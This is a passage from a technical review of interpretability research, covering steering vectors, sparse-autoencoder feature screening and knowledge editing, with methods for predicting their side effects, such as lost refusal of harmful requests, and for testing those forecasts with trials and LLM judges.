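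Σ also doesn't measure how later layers use a direction. A model rarely has to refuse anything in ordinary text, so the directions that control refusal may contribute little to Σ, and COAST could disturb them while barely raising its damage score. The score is therefore better suited to forecasting a loss of general ability than a change in an uncommon but important behaviour. Nguyen and colleagues allow other choices of Σ, so a user who knew such directions could give them extra weight.

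### Protecting a named behaviour by training

The remaining methods use training to protect a chosen behaviour. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) adjusts the steering vector itself, penalising any drop in the probability of refusing harmful requests while trying to preserve the vector's intended effect and avoid new refusals of harmless requests. The method measures refusal in the model's output, so it doesn't have to assume that refusal is represented by a single direction.

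Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *STR*, instead change the model by replacing the MLP at the steered layer with a transcoder, a wider network that imitates the MLP but activates few of its units at a time. During training they apply a temporary steering vector and reward a stronger target behaviour, unchanged responses to harmful requests under steering, and unchanged output without steering. They then discard that vector, freeze the transcoder and build ordinary steering vectors on it.

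The table gives results for three models steered towards corrigibility with difference-of-means vectors and tested on harmful requests from datasets not used in training. Corrigibility is the average probability of the corrigible answer, and harmful compliance is the share of harmful requests that the model fulfilled.

| Model and measure | Original, unsteered | Original, steered | Replacement, unsteered | Replacement, steered |
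|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, corrigibility | 77.1% | 80.3% | 78.5% | 79.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B, harmful compliance | 11.4% | 45.9% | 10.9% | 14.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, corrigibility | 76.7% | 83.2% | 79.3% | 82.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, harmful compliance | 17.2% | 25.8% | 16.3% | 14.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B, corrigibility | 73.2% | 81.5% | 78.2% | 84.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B, harmful compliance | 10.9% | 32.8% | 11.1% | 12.3% |

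The replacement removed most or all of the increase in harmful compliance, but part of the gain in corrigibility came from the replacement rather than from steering. In Gemma 3 4B, steering raised corrigibility by 3.2 points in the original model but only 1.0 in the replacement. For each point of corrigibility gained by steering, harmful compliance rose by about 11 points in the original and 3.5 in the replacement. The replacement therefore reduced the increase per point by about two-thirds and the total increase by about 90%. In Gemma 3 12B, both reductions were about 90%.

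The protection carried over to new collections of harmful requests, but Yu and colleagues did not test whether it extended to other kinds of behaviour. Replacing an MLP is also a lasting change to the model and may have side effects of its own. An editor using either training method still has to decide which behaviours to protect, and a forecast of side effects can help them choose before training begins.

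## Screening sparse-autoencoder features before steering with them

The steering methods described so far build a vector for a chosen behaviour. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead supplies thousands of ready-made directions, and the forecaster has to choose among them.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to rebuild a model's activations from a few active features. Its encoder turns an activation x into a long list of numbers, a = σ(W_enc x + b_enc), nearly all of them zero. Its decoder rebuilds the activation as W_dec a + b_dec. Each entry of a is one feature, and the matching column of W_dec is that feature's decoder direction d. If only features 7 and 90 are active, at 3.0 and 0.5, the rebuilt activation is 3.0d₇ + 0.5d₉₀ + b_dec. One widely used SAE for Gemma 2 2B has 16,384 features in a residual stream of 2,304 dimensions, so the decoder directions can't all be perpendicular.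 Steering with a feature adds αd to the residual stream, for a chosen strength α.

### Choosing features by their effect on the output

People usually choose a feature by looking at the text that activates it, which can mislead them about what steering with it will do. *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* (Chalnev, Siu and Conmy, 2024) describes a feature in Gemma 2 2B that is active on the month in dates such as "1st of January". Steering with it made the model write the digits of years, which usually follow the month.

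Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, therefore rank features by an output score. They use the unembedding matrix to find the 20 tokens that a decoder direction favours most, then amplify the feature strongly in one run on the prompt "In my experience,". If r is the rank of the best-placed of these tokens, p its probability and |V| the size of the vocabulary, the score is approximately

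(1 − r/|V|) × p

If amplifying a feature makes "hair" the most likely next word, with a probability of 0.8, the feature scores about 0.8. This requires one run with the feature amplified, so the score is the result of a very short trial rather than a pure forecast.

In Gemma 2 2B and 9B, most features in the first half of the layers scored near zero, and high scores appeared in the last third. Without filtering, steered texts contained an average of 0.5 to 0.6 of the feature's own tokens. Keeping only features that scored at least 0.9 raised the average to between 1.1 and 1.4. The test is partly circular because the score and the measure of success use the same 20 tokens.

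A second test avoids this problem by having a language model judge whether the text expresses the concept, reads fluently and follows the instruction. Keeping only features that scored at least 0.1 raised the average rating in Gemma 2 9B, on a scale from 0 to 2, from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31, or by factors of 1.9 and 1.2. Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement, but they compare their results with lower scores from an earlier study rather than with their own unfiltered runs. The filter doesn't help an editor whose concept has only low-scoring features.

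The result has held up in other SAEs. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three models and found that selecting features by output score multiplied the average steering score by 1.7 to 1.8. Steering improved even more when they ranked features by how much amplifying them changes the average log-probability of the most likely next tokens, in either direction. But they tried several groups of features and kept the one that steered best for each SAE, so this choice may account for part of the gain. Across the 90 SAEs, the interpretability of an SAE's features correlated only weakly with how well it steers (Kendall's τ = 0.298).

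When the output of interest is known, its gradient can replace the trial run. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) shows why a feature's correlation with the output is not enough. Suppose two coordinates of the activation are always equal in ordinary text, and the output depends only on the second. A probe that reads the first predicts the output perfectly on that text, yet steering the first alone changes nothing. The gradient along the first coordinate is zero, which correctly predicts that steering it will have no effect.

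Guo and colleagues removed single features from four models and measured how the log-probability of the answer changed. Among removals that had any effect, the gradient forecast had the right sign in 91% to 97% of cases, compared with 17% to 35% for a linear probe. The probe scored so low partly because it read only the last token, while many of the features were active only at earlier tokens, and a forecast of zero counted as wrong.

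For steering, the gradient forecast was nearly exact for small steps and usually had the right sign at a strength equal to the feature's highest natural activation. At five times that strength, it failed for most features. To deal with the weakness of correlations, *CorrSteer* (2025) instead uses them only to pick candidates, then discards any that don't help when steered.

### Stability and collateral spread

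A feature with a strong effect on the output may also have side effects. In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) tried to predict these side effects for 300 features in each of four models: GPT-2 Small, Pythia 70M, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Duan added each feature's decoder direction at the last token of 48 short texts, at a strength of 1.

The first measure, stability, is the average cosine between the change in logits on each text and the mean change over all texts. A feature that pushes the logits in the same direction on every text has a stability of 1. Absolute stability ignores the sign of each cosine. If a feature changes two logits by (1, 0) on two texts and by (−1, 0) on a third, its signed stability is 0.33 but its absolute stability is 1. A feature with high absolute stability can therefore still do the opposite of what the editor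 wants on some inputs.

The second measure, collateral spread, is the number of SAE features in a later layer whose activation changes by more than 0.05. Duan usually divides it by the length of the change in logits, so that a feature doesn't score well merely because it has little effect. If steering disturbs 14 later features and the change in logits has a length of 3.5, the collateral per unit of effect is 4. The count includes wanted changes as well as unwanted ones, such as the later wedding features that steering towards weddings should activate.

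The predictors need only the weights and unsteered text, and they fall into four families:

- **Decoder geometry** includes the lengths of the feature's encoder and decoder vectors, and its crowding, which is the average absolute cosine between its decoder direction and the nearest others.
- **Activation statistics** describe how often and how strongly the feature is active.
- **Co-activation** describes how many other features are active at the same time.
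- **Direct effect on the logits** is the decoder direction multiplied by the unembedding matrix, summarised by its size and by how few tokens it concentrates on.

The choice is based on a first-order argument that a direction that overlaps with many others should change more of what later layers use. A regression then combined the predictors except activation strength. The table gives the regression's average gain in Spearman correlation over two simple baselines, and its correlations with two of the eight measured outcomes.

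| Model | Gain over firing frequency | Gain over activation strength | Correlation with signed stability | Correlation with collateral count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.390 | 0.249 | 0.554 | 0.556 |
| Pythia 70M | 0.421 | 0.299 | 0.590 | 0.613 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.193 | 0.182 | 0.396 | 0.381 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.451 | 0.386 | 0.447 | 0.631 |

How often a feature fires barely correlates with these two outcomes (−0.05 to 0.14), so it is an easy baseline to beat. The correlations in the last two columns are more informative than the gains over it.

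### Does the screen find cleaner features?

To test whether the forecasts could be used to select features, Duan fitted the regression on some of the features, ranked the rest by predicted cleanliness, and steered on new texts with the 25 to 32 highest- and lowest-ranked features. The cleanliness score combined high absolute stability with low collateral per unit of effect. The table shows the results for the main set of predictors in each model. An asterisk marks a difference with p < 0.05.

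| Model | Stability, ranked clean | Stability, ranked messy | Collateral per effect, ranked clean | Collateral per effect, ranked messy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.610* | 0.538 | 3.49* | 4.01 |
| Pythia 70M | 0.879* | 0.803 | 0.682 | 0.707 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.174 | 0.214 | 0.433* | 0.450 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.209* | 0.281 |

Only GPT-2 improved on both measures, and its collateral result isn't statistically significant under the stricter of two corrections for multiple tests. In Pythia, the features ranked clean were more stable but disturbed a slightly larger number of later features (25.9 compared with 23.3). Their collateral per unit of effect was lower only because they changed the logits more. Llama had the largest reduction in collateral, about 26%, with no difference in the size of the effect.

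The result for Gemma is weaker than a reader might infer from its asterisk. Collateral fell by only 4%, and part of that drop came from slightly larger effects. The features ranked clean were no better than randomly chosen ones (0.433 compared with 0.434), so the screen helped to avoid the worst features but not to find good ones. In GPT-2, the features ranked clean were more stable than random ones, but their collateral was not clearly lower.

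Gemma's poor result may be partly due to the choice of measure. The screen used absolute stability, which the predictors could not forecast in that model (a correlation of 0.03), although they could forecast signed stability. A screen based only on geometry did separate the groups on signed stability, at 0.101 and 0.082. But both values are very low. Completely unrelated changes would give about 0.06 over 256 texts, so even Gemma's better features had very different effects from one text to the next.

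The edits were also much weaker than the ones people use to change a model's behaviour. In the screening test, they changed each vocabulary token's logit by an average of about 0.02 in GPT-2, 0.04 in Llama, 0.07 in Gemma and 0.17 in Pythia, too little to alter most text. When Duan doubled the strength in GPT-2, the features ranked clean were still more stable, but the difference in collateral was no longer significant. A forecaster should therefore repeat the measurements at the strength they plan to use.

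### A method that transfers and a mechanism that does not

The best single predictor differed between models. In GPT-2, crowding predicted collateral best, with a correlation of 0.466. In Pythia and Llama, the best predictor was the size of the direct effect on the logits (0.391 and 0.464). In Gemma, the strongest correlation was between encoder vector length and signed stability (0.350).

Duan concludes that the method transfers between models, although the mechanism differs. Fitting a new regression for each model kept beating the baselines, but no fixed rule, such as avoiding crowded features, worked in all four models. Forecasting for a given feature therefore requires steering with a sample of other features from the same SAE, though not with the feature itself. With 300 features and 48 texts each, this takes 14,400 short runs and no text generation. The regression can then rank all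 the remaining features.

A new SAE for the same model may also need a new sample. For a Llama SAE four times as wide, the regression still predicted side effects well, but the screen's advantage in collateral shrank from 0.072 to 0.046 and was no longer significant. With only 25 features in each group, the drop could be due to chance.

### The minimum strength a feature needs

*Look Before You Steer* predicts a different property, the smallest steering strength that raises the refusal rate by 10 percentage points on 100 safety-related prompts. The study tried eight positive strengths from 0.25 to 20 for each feature. Its main predictor is neighbour density, the average cosine between a feature's decoder direction and those of its 50 nearest neighbours. This measure is almost the same as Duan's crowding and can be computed from the SAE's weights alone.

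Features in dense neighbourhoods usually needed less steering strength. The table gives the Spearman correlation between neighbour density and minimum strength, first for all features and then only for those that reached the threshold.

| Model and layer | Never reached the threshold | All features | Features that reached it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | 12% | −0.21 | −0.29 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20, wider SAE | 11% | −0.39 | −0.44 |
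| Gemma 2 2B, layer 22 | 27% | −0.22 | −0.51 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 3% | −0.52 | −0.546 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 36 | 46% | −0.26 | −0.33 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 | 0% | −0.19 | −0.19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 23 | 0% | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| Qwen3 8B, layer 18 | 13% | +0.28 | 0.01 |

The study emphasises the last column, which covers only the features that reach the threshold. A forecaster doesn't know beforehand which features those will be, so the correlations for all features are the relevant ones. At layer 22 of Gemma 2 2B, the correlation for all features is less than half the one in the last column.

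In Qwen the relationship has the opposite sign. Features that never reached the threshold tended to be in denser neighbourhoods, so a rule learned on Gemma would favour features that don't work in Qwen. The study suggests that the Qwen SAE's training made its decoder directions more uniform. The correlation was also not significant at layer 24 of Gemma 2 2B, a very late layer, where much of the steered text was incoherent because the same settings pushed about 2.5 times as hard as at layer 22. But depth alone doesn't explain the pattern, since the correlation was stronger at layer 22 than at layer 20.

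Geometry could be used to rank features but not to predict how much strength they needed. In four of the five Gemma settings in the table, a regression on the study's three predictors explained between −0.5% and 7% of the variance in new data. In the fifth, layer 36 of the 9B model, it did much worse than always guessing the average. The predictions were poor partly because minimum strengths varied little on this coarse scale. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, 87 of the 88 features that worked needed a strength of 2, 3 or 5. Trying those three in order would find the minimum almost every time, so predicting it would save at most two trials per feature.

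The study also measured refusal imperfectly, using a keyword classifier that recognised only 57.5% of refusals and mostly missed those without a standard phrase such as "I cannot". If the classifier misses the same share at every steering strength, a measured rise of 10 points corresponds to a true rise of about 17. The study argues that the true correlations are therefore probably stronger than the reported ones, which would follow if the missed refusals were unrelated to geometry. But if features in dense neighbourhoods produce more of the standard phrases, the classifier would make them look easier to steer than they are. The refusal rates also leave out incoherent answers, about 24% of the total at layer 20, so a feature may count as effective at a strength that makes many answers incoherent.

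### Cheap features may not be clean

Overlap between decoder directions could explain both results. If two directions have a cosine of 0.3, steering along the first at a strength of 5 also moves the activation by 1.5 along the second. The editor needs less strength if the second feature also promotes refusal, but if it represents something else, the extra movement is a side effect. A screen for features that need little strength may therefore select ones with more side effects, as GPT-2's correlation of 0.466 between crowding and collateral suggests.

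Neither study tested both properties on the same features. Duan used one fixed strength and did not look for the strength that produces a given behaviour, and *Look Before You Steer* left side effects to future work. Both studies included Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, but steered them at different layers and with different SAEs. Crowding alone also predicted collateral much less well in Gemma (0.17) than in GPT-2 (0.43), and not at all in Pythia (−0.05). It is therefore plausible that features that need little strength to produce a behaviour tend to have more side effects, but nobody has demonstrated this within a single model.

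Even if crowded features disturb other features more at a fixed strength, they may disturb them less at the strength an editor would use. Suppose the disturbance is proportional to strength, and a crowded feature moves other features by a total of 15 per unit of strength, while an isolated one moves them by 10. If the crowded feature needs a strength of 2 to produce the intended effect and the isolated one needs 5, the totals are 30 and 50, so the crowded feature disturbs less. If the isolated feature needs only 2.5, its total is 25, so it disturbs less. To compare two features fairly, the forecaster has to measure the disturbance from each at the minimum strength it needs.

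SAEs often split one concept among several features with similar decoder directions, so when a feature has many close neighbours, most of them may represent variants of the same concept. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, tested whether such neighbours are useful for steering. In feature sets chosen by four existing methods, they replaced some lower-ranked features with close neighbours of the top-ranked ones. Success rates rose in all 24 comparisons across two models and three tasks, by 1.4 points on average, and fluency hardly changed.

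In *Look Before You Steer*, the neighbours of easily steered features were about 3.4 times as aligned with refusal as the neighbours of features that were hard to steer. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the study defined the refusal direction as the average of the selected features' own decoder directions. Features that cluster together tend to have neighbours close to that average, whether or not those neighbours promote refusal. Examining what activates the nearest neighbours, or computing their gradients for the intended output, would be a more independent check.

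An editor can also build a new direction instead of choosing an existing feature. Chalnev and colleagues measured how 50,000 steering vectors changed the SAE features active in text generated by Gemma 2 2B. They fitted a linear map that predicts these changes for any vector, then used it to construct vectors that raise one chosen feature and move the others as little as possible. Across nine topics, these vectors averaged 0.360 at their best strength on a 0-to-1 score combining topic and coherence, compared with 0.217 for difference-of-means vectors and 0.129 for ordinary decoder directions. The map is fitted to steered text, so it predicts side effects without assuming that the features disturbed will be the chosen feature's neighbours in the decoder, but collecting the data takes far more computation than either screen.

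## Testing a forecast against a small trial

A correlation measured on one model, with one editing method and one list of behaviours, may not hold if any of these changes. Before relying on a forecast, people should therefore compare it with the measured effects of a few edits. A small trial can show that a forecast does worse than a simple rule, but showing that it is good takes more data.

### Designing the trial

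The forecaster should write down the predictions, the settings behind them and the measure of success before looking at any results. Settings chosen afterwards can change the verdict, as they did for the propagation map that Ong and colleagues use to forecast side effects. With a fixed setting, the map did worse than a simpler probe in Gemma 3 12B. When they instead selected the setting using the measured side effects of other behaviours, the average correlation for a new steered behaviour rose from 0.27 to 0.35 in Gemma 3 4B and from 0.33 to 0.39 in Gemma 3 12B, and stayed at 0.35 in Qwen. Because the selection never used the behaviour under test, the higher figures are fair for a forecaster who already has steering results from the same model, but one without such results should expect the lower figures.

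A trial also has to hold out whole facts or behaviours. Suppose it covers ten questions about each of 20 people, and the forecaster fits a predictor to a random half of the questions. Questions in this trial that begin with the same name share a key, so the fitting data already include the effects of edits on nearly every person in the other half. Splitting the questions by person avoids this overlap. To test forecasts for a new steering vector, the forecaster should leave every measured effect of that vector out of the fit. For a newly added behaviour, the forecaster should leave out every vector's effect on that behaviour.

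The forecast then has to beat a trivial baseline. By a lenient test, a typical vector in Ong and colleagues' data changed 28 of 66 other behaviours in Gemma 3 4B and 35 in Qwen. Someone picking behaviours at random would be right about half the time, so a forecast with the same hit rate is no better than guessing. Copying the measured side effects of the most similar vector is a much stronger baseline. It reached correlations of 0.47 to 0.52 for new steered behaviours, so it is a better choice than the propagation method for anyone who already has measurements for about fifty vectors.

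The edit also has a baseline, which is a prompt that asks for the behaviour. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models. No activation-steering method had a stronger intended effect than prompting without causing more side effects overall.

Finally, the forecaster should repeat the measurement, because noise limits how well any forecast can score. One way is to split the prompts into two halves, measure every effect on each half, and compute the correlation r between the two sets of results. If the noise in the two halves is independent, a perfect forecast would correlate with the full measurements at

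ceiling = √(2r / (1 + r))

The fraction estimates the reliability of the full trial, which has twice as many prompts as each half. The ceiling is the square root of that reliability because the measurements are noisy but a perfect forecast is not. In Gemma 3 4B, r was 0.52 and the ceiling was 0.83, so noise explains little of why a forecast would score only 0.35. If r were 0.1, the ceiling would be 0.43, and a score of 0.35 would be close to the best the trial allows.

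The ceiling depends on which behaviours the trial includes. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) simulated a judge that was wrong on 4.72% of checklist items. A standard reliability coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68, depending only on how much the judged answers differed in quality. A trial limited to behaviours that hardly respond to steering will likewise have a low ceiling, no matter how careful the measurement is.

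The number of behaviours also affects how precisely a trial can estimate a correlation. For a measured correlation of 0.35, the 95% confidence interval is roughly −0.1 to 0.7 with 20 independent behaviours and about 0.1 to 0.5 with 67. Behaviours that rise and fall together count as fewer independent ones, which widens the interval.

### Turning a correlation into a decision

If forecasts and measured effects follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r, the forecast puts a random pair of effects in the right order with probability

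1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

A Spearman correlation ρ corresponds to a slightly larger r, 2 sin(πρ/6), so a Spearman correlation of 0.35 means that about 62% of pairs are in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. A correlation of 0.85, near the top of what Baser and colleagues found for damaged facts, means about 83%. Ong and colleagues counted pairs directly and found 58% to 62% in the right order, which corresponds to correlations of about 0.25 to 0.35 under the formula. Many of the errors involved effects of similar size. Among the quarter of pairs whose effects differed most, 70% to 73% were in the right order.

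An auditor with a new steering vector might have the budget to test seven of 67 behaviours. If Ong and colleagues' hit rates for five picks also hold for seven, the auditor would find fewer than one of the largest tenth of side effects by choosing at random, about two with the propagation method, and three or four by choosing the behaviours that reacted most to earlier vectors. An average vector has six or seven side effects this large, so the audit would miss several with any of these methods.

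Suppose the auditor picks the seven largest forecasts, and forecasts that large have the right sign 73% of the time, which is within the range for the three models. About five of the seven signs will be right. If the errors are independent, the chance that all seven are right is only 11%. Always guessing the more common direction, which is right 55% of the time, would get about four right. The forecast therefore adds roughly one correct sign, which is too little to justify testing for a change in only one direction. The 73% applies only to the largest forecasts, so it may be too high for behaviours picked by their average reaction.

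These seven tests are too few to check the forecast itself. A rule that is 55% accurate would get at least five of seven signs right 32% of the time. A one-sided test at the 5% level would need about 45 independent signs to have an 80% chance of distinguishing 73% accuracy from 55%.

### An outcome outside the usual tests

A trial only checks the outcomes it was designed to measure. For weight edits, trials usually check whether the fact changed, whether the change holds when the question is paraphrased, and whether unrelated answers stayed the same. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence*, instead examined how a model chooses between its own memory and a document in the prompt.

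The main test used 174 facts that Qwen2.5 7B knew well and that none of the edits concerned. For each fact, Anand put a passage in the prompt and measured

M = log P(alternative answer) − log P(remembered answer)

A positive M means the model favours the alternative. Some passages matched the model's memory. In the others, the alternative was a genuine update, a plain false claim or a false claim with unsupported authority. Anand then made 1,000 edits about other subjects and repeated the measurement with the same passages.

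| Change to the model | MMLU | Perplexity | Spread of M, false claims | Rise in selective error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.75% | 9.80 | 1.000 | 0 |
| Random noise of matched size | 62.50% | 9.90 | 0.978 | 0.005 |
| LoRA, gentle setting | 62.75% | 28.96 | 0.640 | 0.107 |
| MEMIT | 60.50% | 11.49 | 0.622 | 0.102 |

MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The spread is the standard deviation of M relative to the unedited model. The gentle LoRA edits left the MMLU score unchanged but reduced the spread by 36%. Random changes of matched size reduced the spread by 2%.

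A smaller spread isn't necessarily harmful, so Anand also measured selective error, the error rate when the model answers only the questions with the largest margins, averaged over all possible cut-offs. Selective error rose about twenty times as much after the LoRA edits as after random noise. Among the most confident quarter of decisions, the error rate rose from 21.7% to 34.2%.

The LoRA edits also caused other damage, nearly tripling perplexity, but general damage does not easily explain the result. Noise strong enough to raise perplexity to 25.97 cut MMLU accuracy to 37.25% but raised selective error by only 0.088.

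All the MMLU scores are multiples of 0.25 points, which suggests a sample of about 400 questions. The standard error would then be about 2.4 points, so accuracy could have dropped slightly even where the scores are identical. Random noise is also an imperfect control for training. With a more aggressive LoRA setting, 100 edits with shuffled answers narrowed the spread as much as 100 real ones, and Anand treats that result as an artefact of fine-tuning. The study lists no shuffled run for the gentle setting, so fine-tuning in general may cause part of that setting's effect too. This objection is weaker for MEMIT, which calculates its weight change directly.

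The LoRA edits moved the model towards its own memory and the MEMIT edits moved it towards the passage, but both made it worse at telling the cases apart. A forecast of average behaviour could have missed this decline. Adding up separate forecasts for each layer would also have failed, because MEMIT's change to any single layer left the spread within 3% of its original value, while all five changes together reduced it by 38%.

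The damage also appeared when the model answered questions from retrieved documents. Accuracy fell from 59.2% to 47.1% after the LoRA edits and to 45.4% after MEMIT. This was a stress test, because every question came with one correct, one outdated and one misleading document.

The usual tests of whether edits succeed can miss large losses of ability. Three of the five combinations of model and editing method fell to chance on MMLU after 1,000 edits, although the edits still succeeded. One of the three was AlphaEdit on Qwen, which scored 51.75% when the same edits were applied in a different order. A trial of many edits should therefore test general ability and apply the edits in more than one order. It should also record the spread of the model's margins, with random changes of the same size as a control.

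### Tests in which every fact should change

Some editors store corrections in an external memory and use a scope classifier to decide whether a stored edit applies to a question. *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (Singh, 2026) examines whether existing question sets can test that decision. Singh tried every available action on 1,689 questions from three datasets: repeating the stored answer, reasoning from retrieved text and ignoring the edits.

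A perfect classifier, which picks a successful action whenever there is one, answered 78.74% of the questions correctly. A one-line rule that never ignores the edits did exactly as well, overall and in all nine combinations of dataset and input format. Because the correct answer to every question was the new one, ignoring the edits succeeded on only 19 questions, and another action also succeeded on each of those.

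Singh then removed the relevant edit from memory for half the questions, which made ignoring the remaining edits the right choice. The perfect classifier now beat the rule by 4.2 percentage points. Even then, ignoring the edits was the only successful action on just 52 questions, so this test confirms the cause but doesn't show how much a good classifier would help in practice. The result also doesn't extend to every editing test, since RippleEdits and the neighbouring prompts in CounterFact include questions whose answers an edit shouldn't change.

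If every fact in a trial should change, a forecast that everything will change gets a perfect score. The trial therefore also needs facts that should stay the same, and negated questions like those Liu and colleagues used. They found that edited models often gave the new answer to these questions.

The way a trial scores answers can also hide failures. According to *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025), standard tests overstate success mainly because they feed the model the correct answer as it generates and cut its output to the correct answer's length. In Singh's tests, the WISE editor passed the software's own check on 141 of 147 edits, but the model wrote the right answer for only 98. A trial should score text that the model writes unaided.

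### Errors in the judge

Steering trials usually rely on a language model to judge the answers. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how its errors distort a measured rate. Let θ be the true share of answers that show a behaviour, q₁ the judge's accuracy when the behaviour is present, and q₀ its accuracy when it is absent. On average,

measured share = (q₁ + q₀ − 1)θ + (1 − q₀)

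With q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.7, true shares of 20% and 40% appear as 42% and 54%, so a 20-point side effect looks like a 12-point one. A forecaster can solve the equation for θ, but needs human labels to estimate q₁ and q₀. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, getting a confidence interval narrower than 10 points took about 200 labels.

The correction assumes that the judge is equally accurate on steered and unsteered text. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) warns that error rates can depend on the text, so they do not generally carry over from one system to another. Suppose the true share stays at 20% and q₁ at 0.9, but steering makes answers longer and q₀ falls from 0.9 to 0.8. The measured share then rises from 26% to 34%, which looks like an 8-point side effect even though the true share has not changed. The human labels should therefore cover both steered and unsteered answers.

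Repeating the trial with the same judge doesn't reveal that judge's errors, because the judge tends to repeat them. The errors can also be mostly in one direction. When Zhu tested a real judge on specially constructed answers, it accepted 10.4% of absent checklist items but rejected only 0.1% of those present.

Published agreement between judges and people varies widely by behaviour. In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026), the judge's scores correlated with average human ratings at 0.80 for brevity but only 0.44 for informality. The human raters also agreed with each other least on informality. In *Steering Without Breaking* (2026), the judge matched the human consensus on 99% of labels for sentiment and 73% for fluency. The annotators were asked whether they agreed with the judge's label, which may have raised both figures. *Controllable LLM Reasoning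 via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) reports 82% agreement on whether steering had made a reasoning strategy more explicit.

Agreement between two judges is weaker evidence than agreement with a human rater. Ong and colleagues' two judges correlated at 0.93, but the main judge's correlation with a human rater ranged from 0.30 to 1.00 across 15 behaviours. The human ratings were not fully independent, because a language model drafted them before the rater corrected them.

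Judges may also miss small effects when they score each answer separately. In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026) found such scores too coarse to detect subtle shifts in emphasis, so they had the judge compare steered and unsteered answers directly.

A forecast can match a judge's scores and still predict human ratings poorly. If a judge's informality scores correlate with human ratings at 0.44, a forecast that predicts those scores perfectly will also correlate with human ratings at only 0.44. When human labels are limited, a forecaster should use them for the behaviours where a wrong forecast would matter most.
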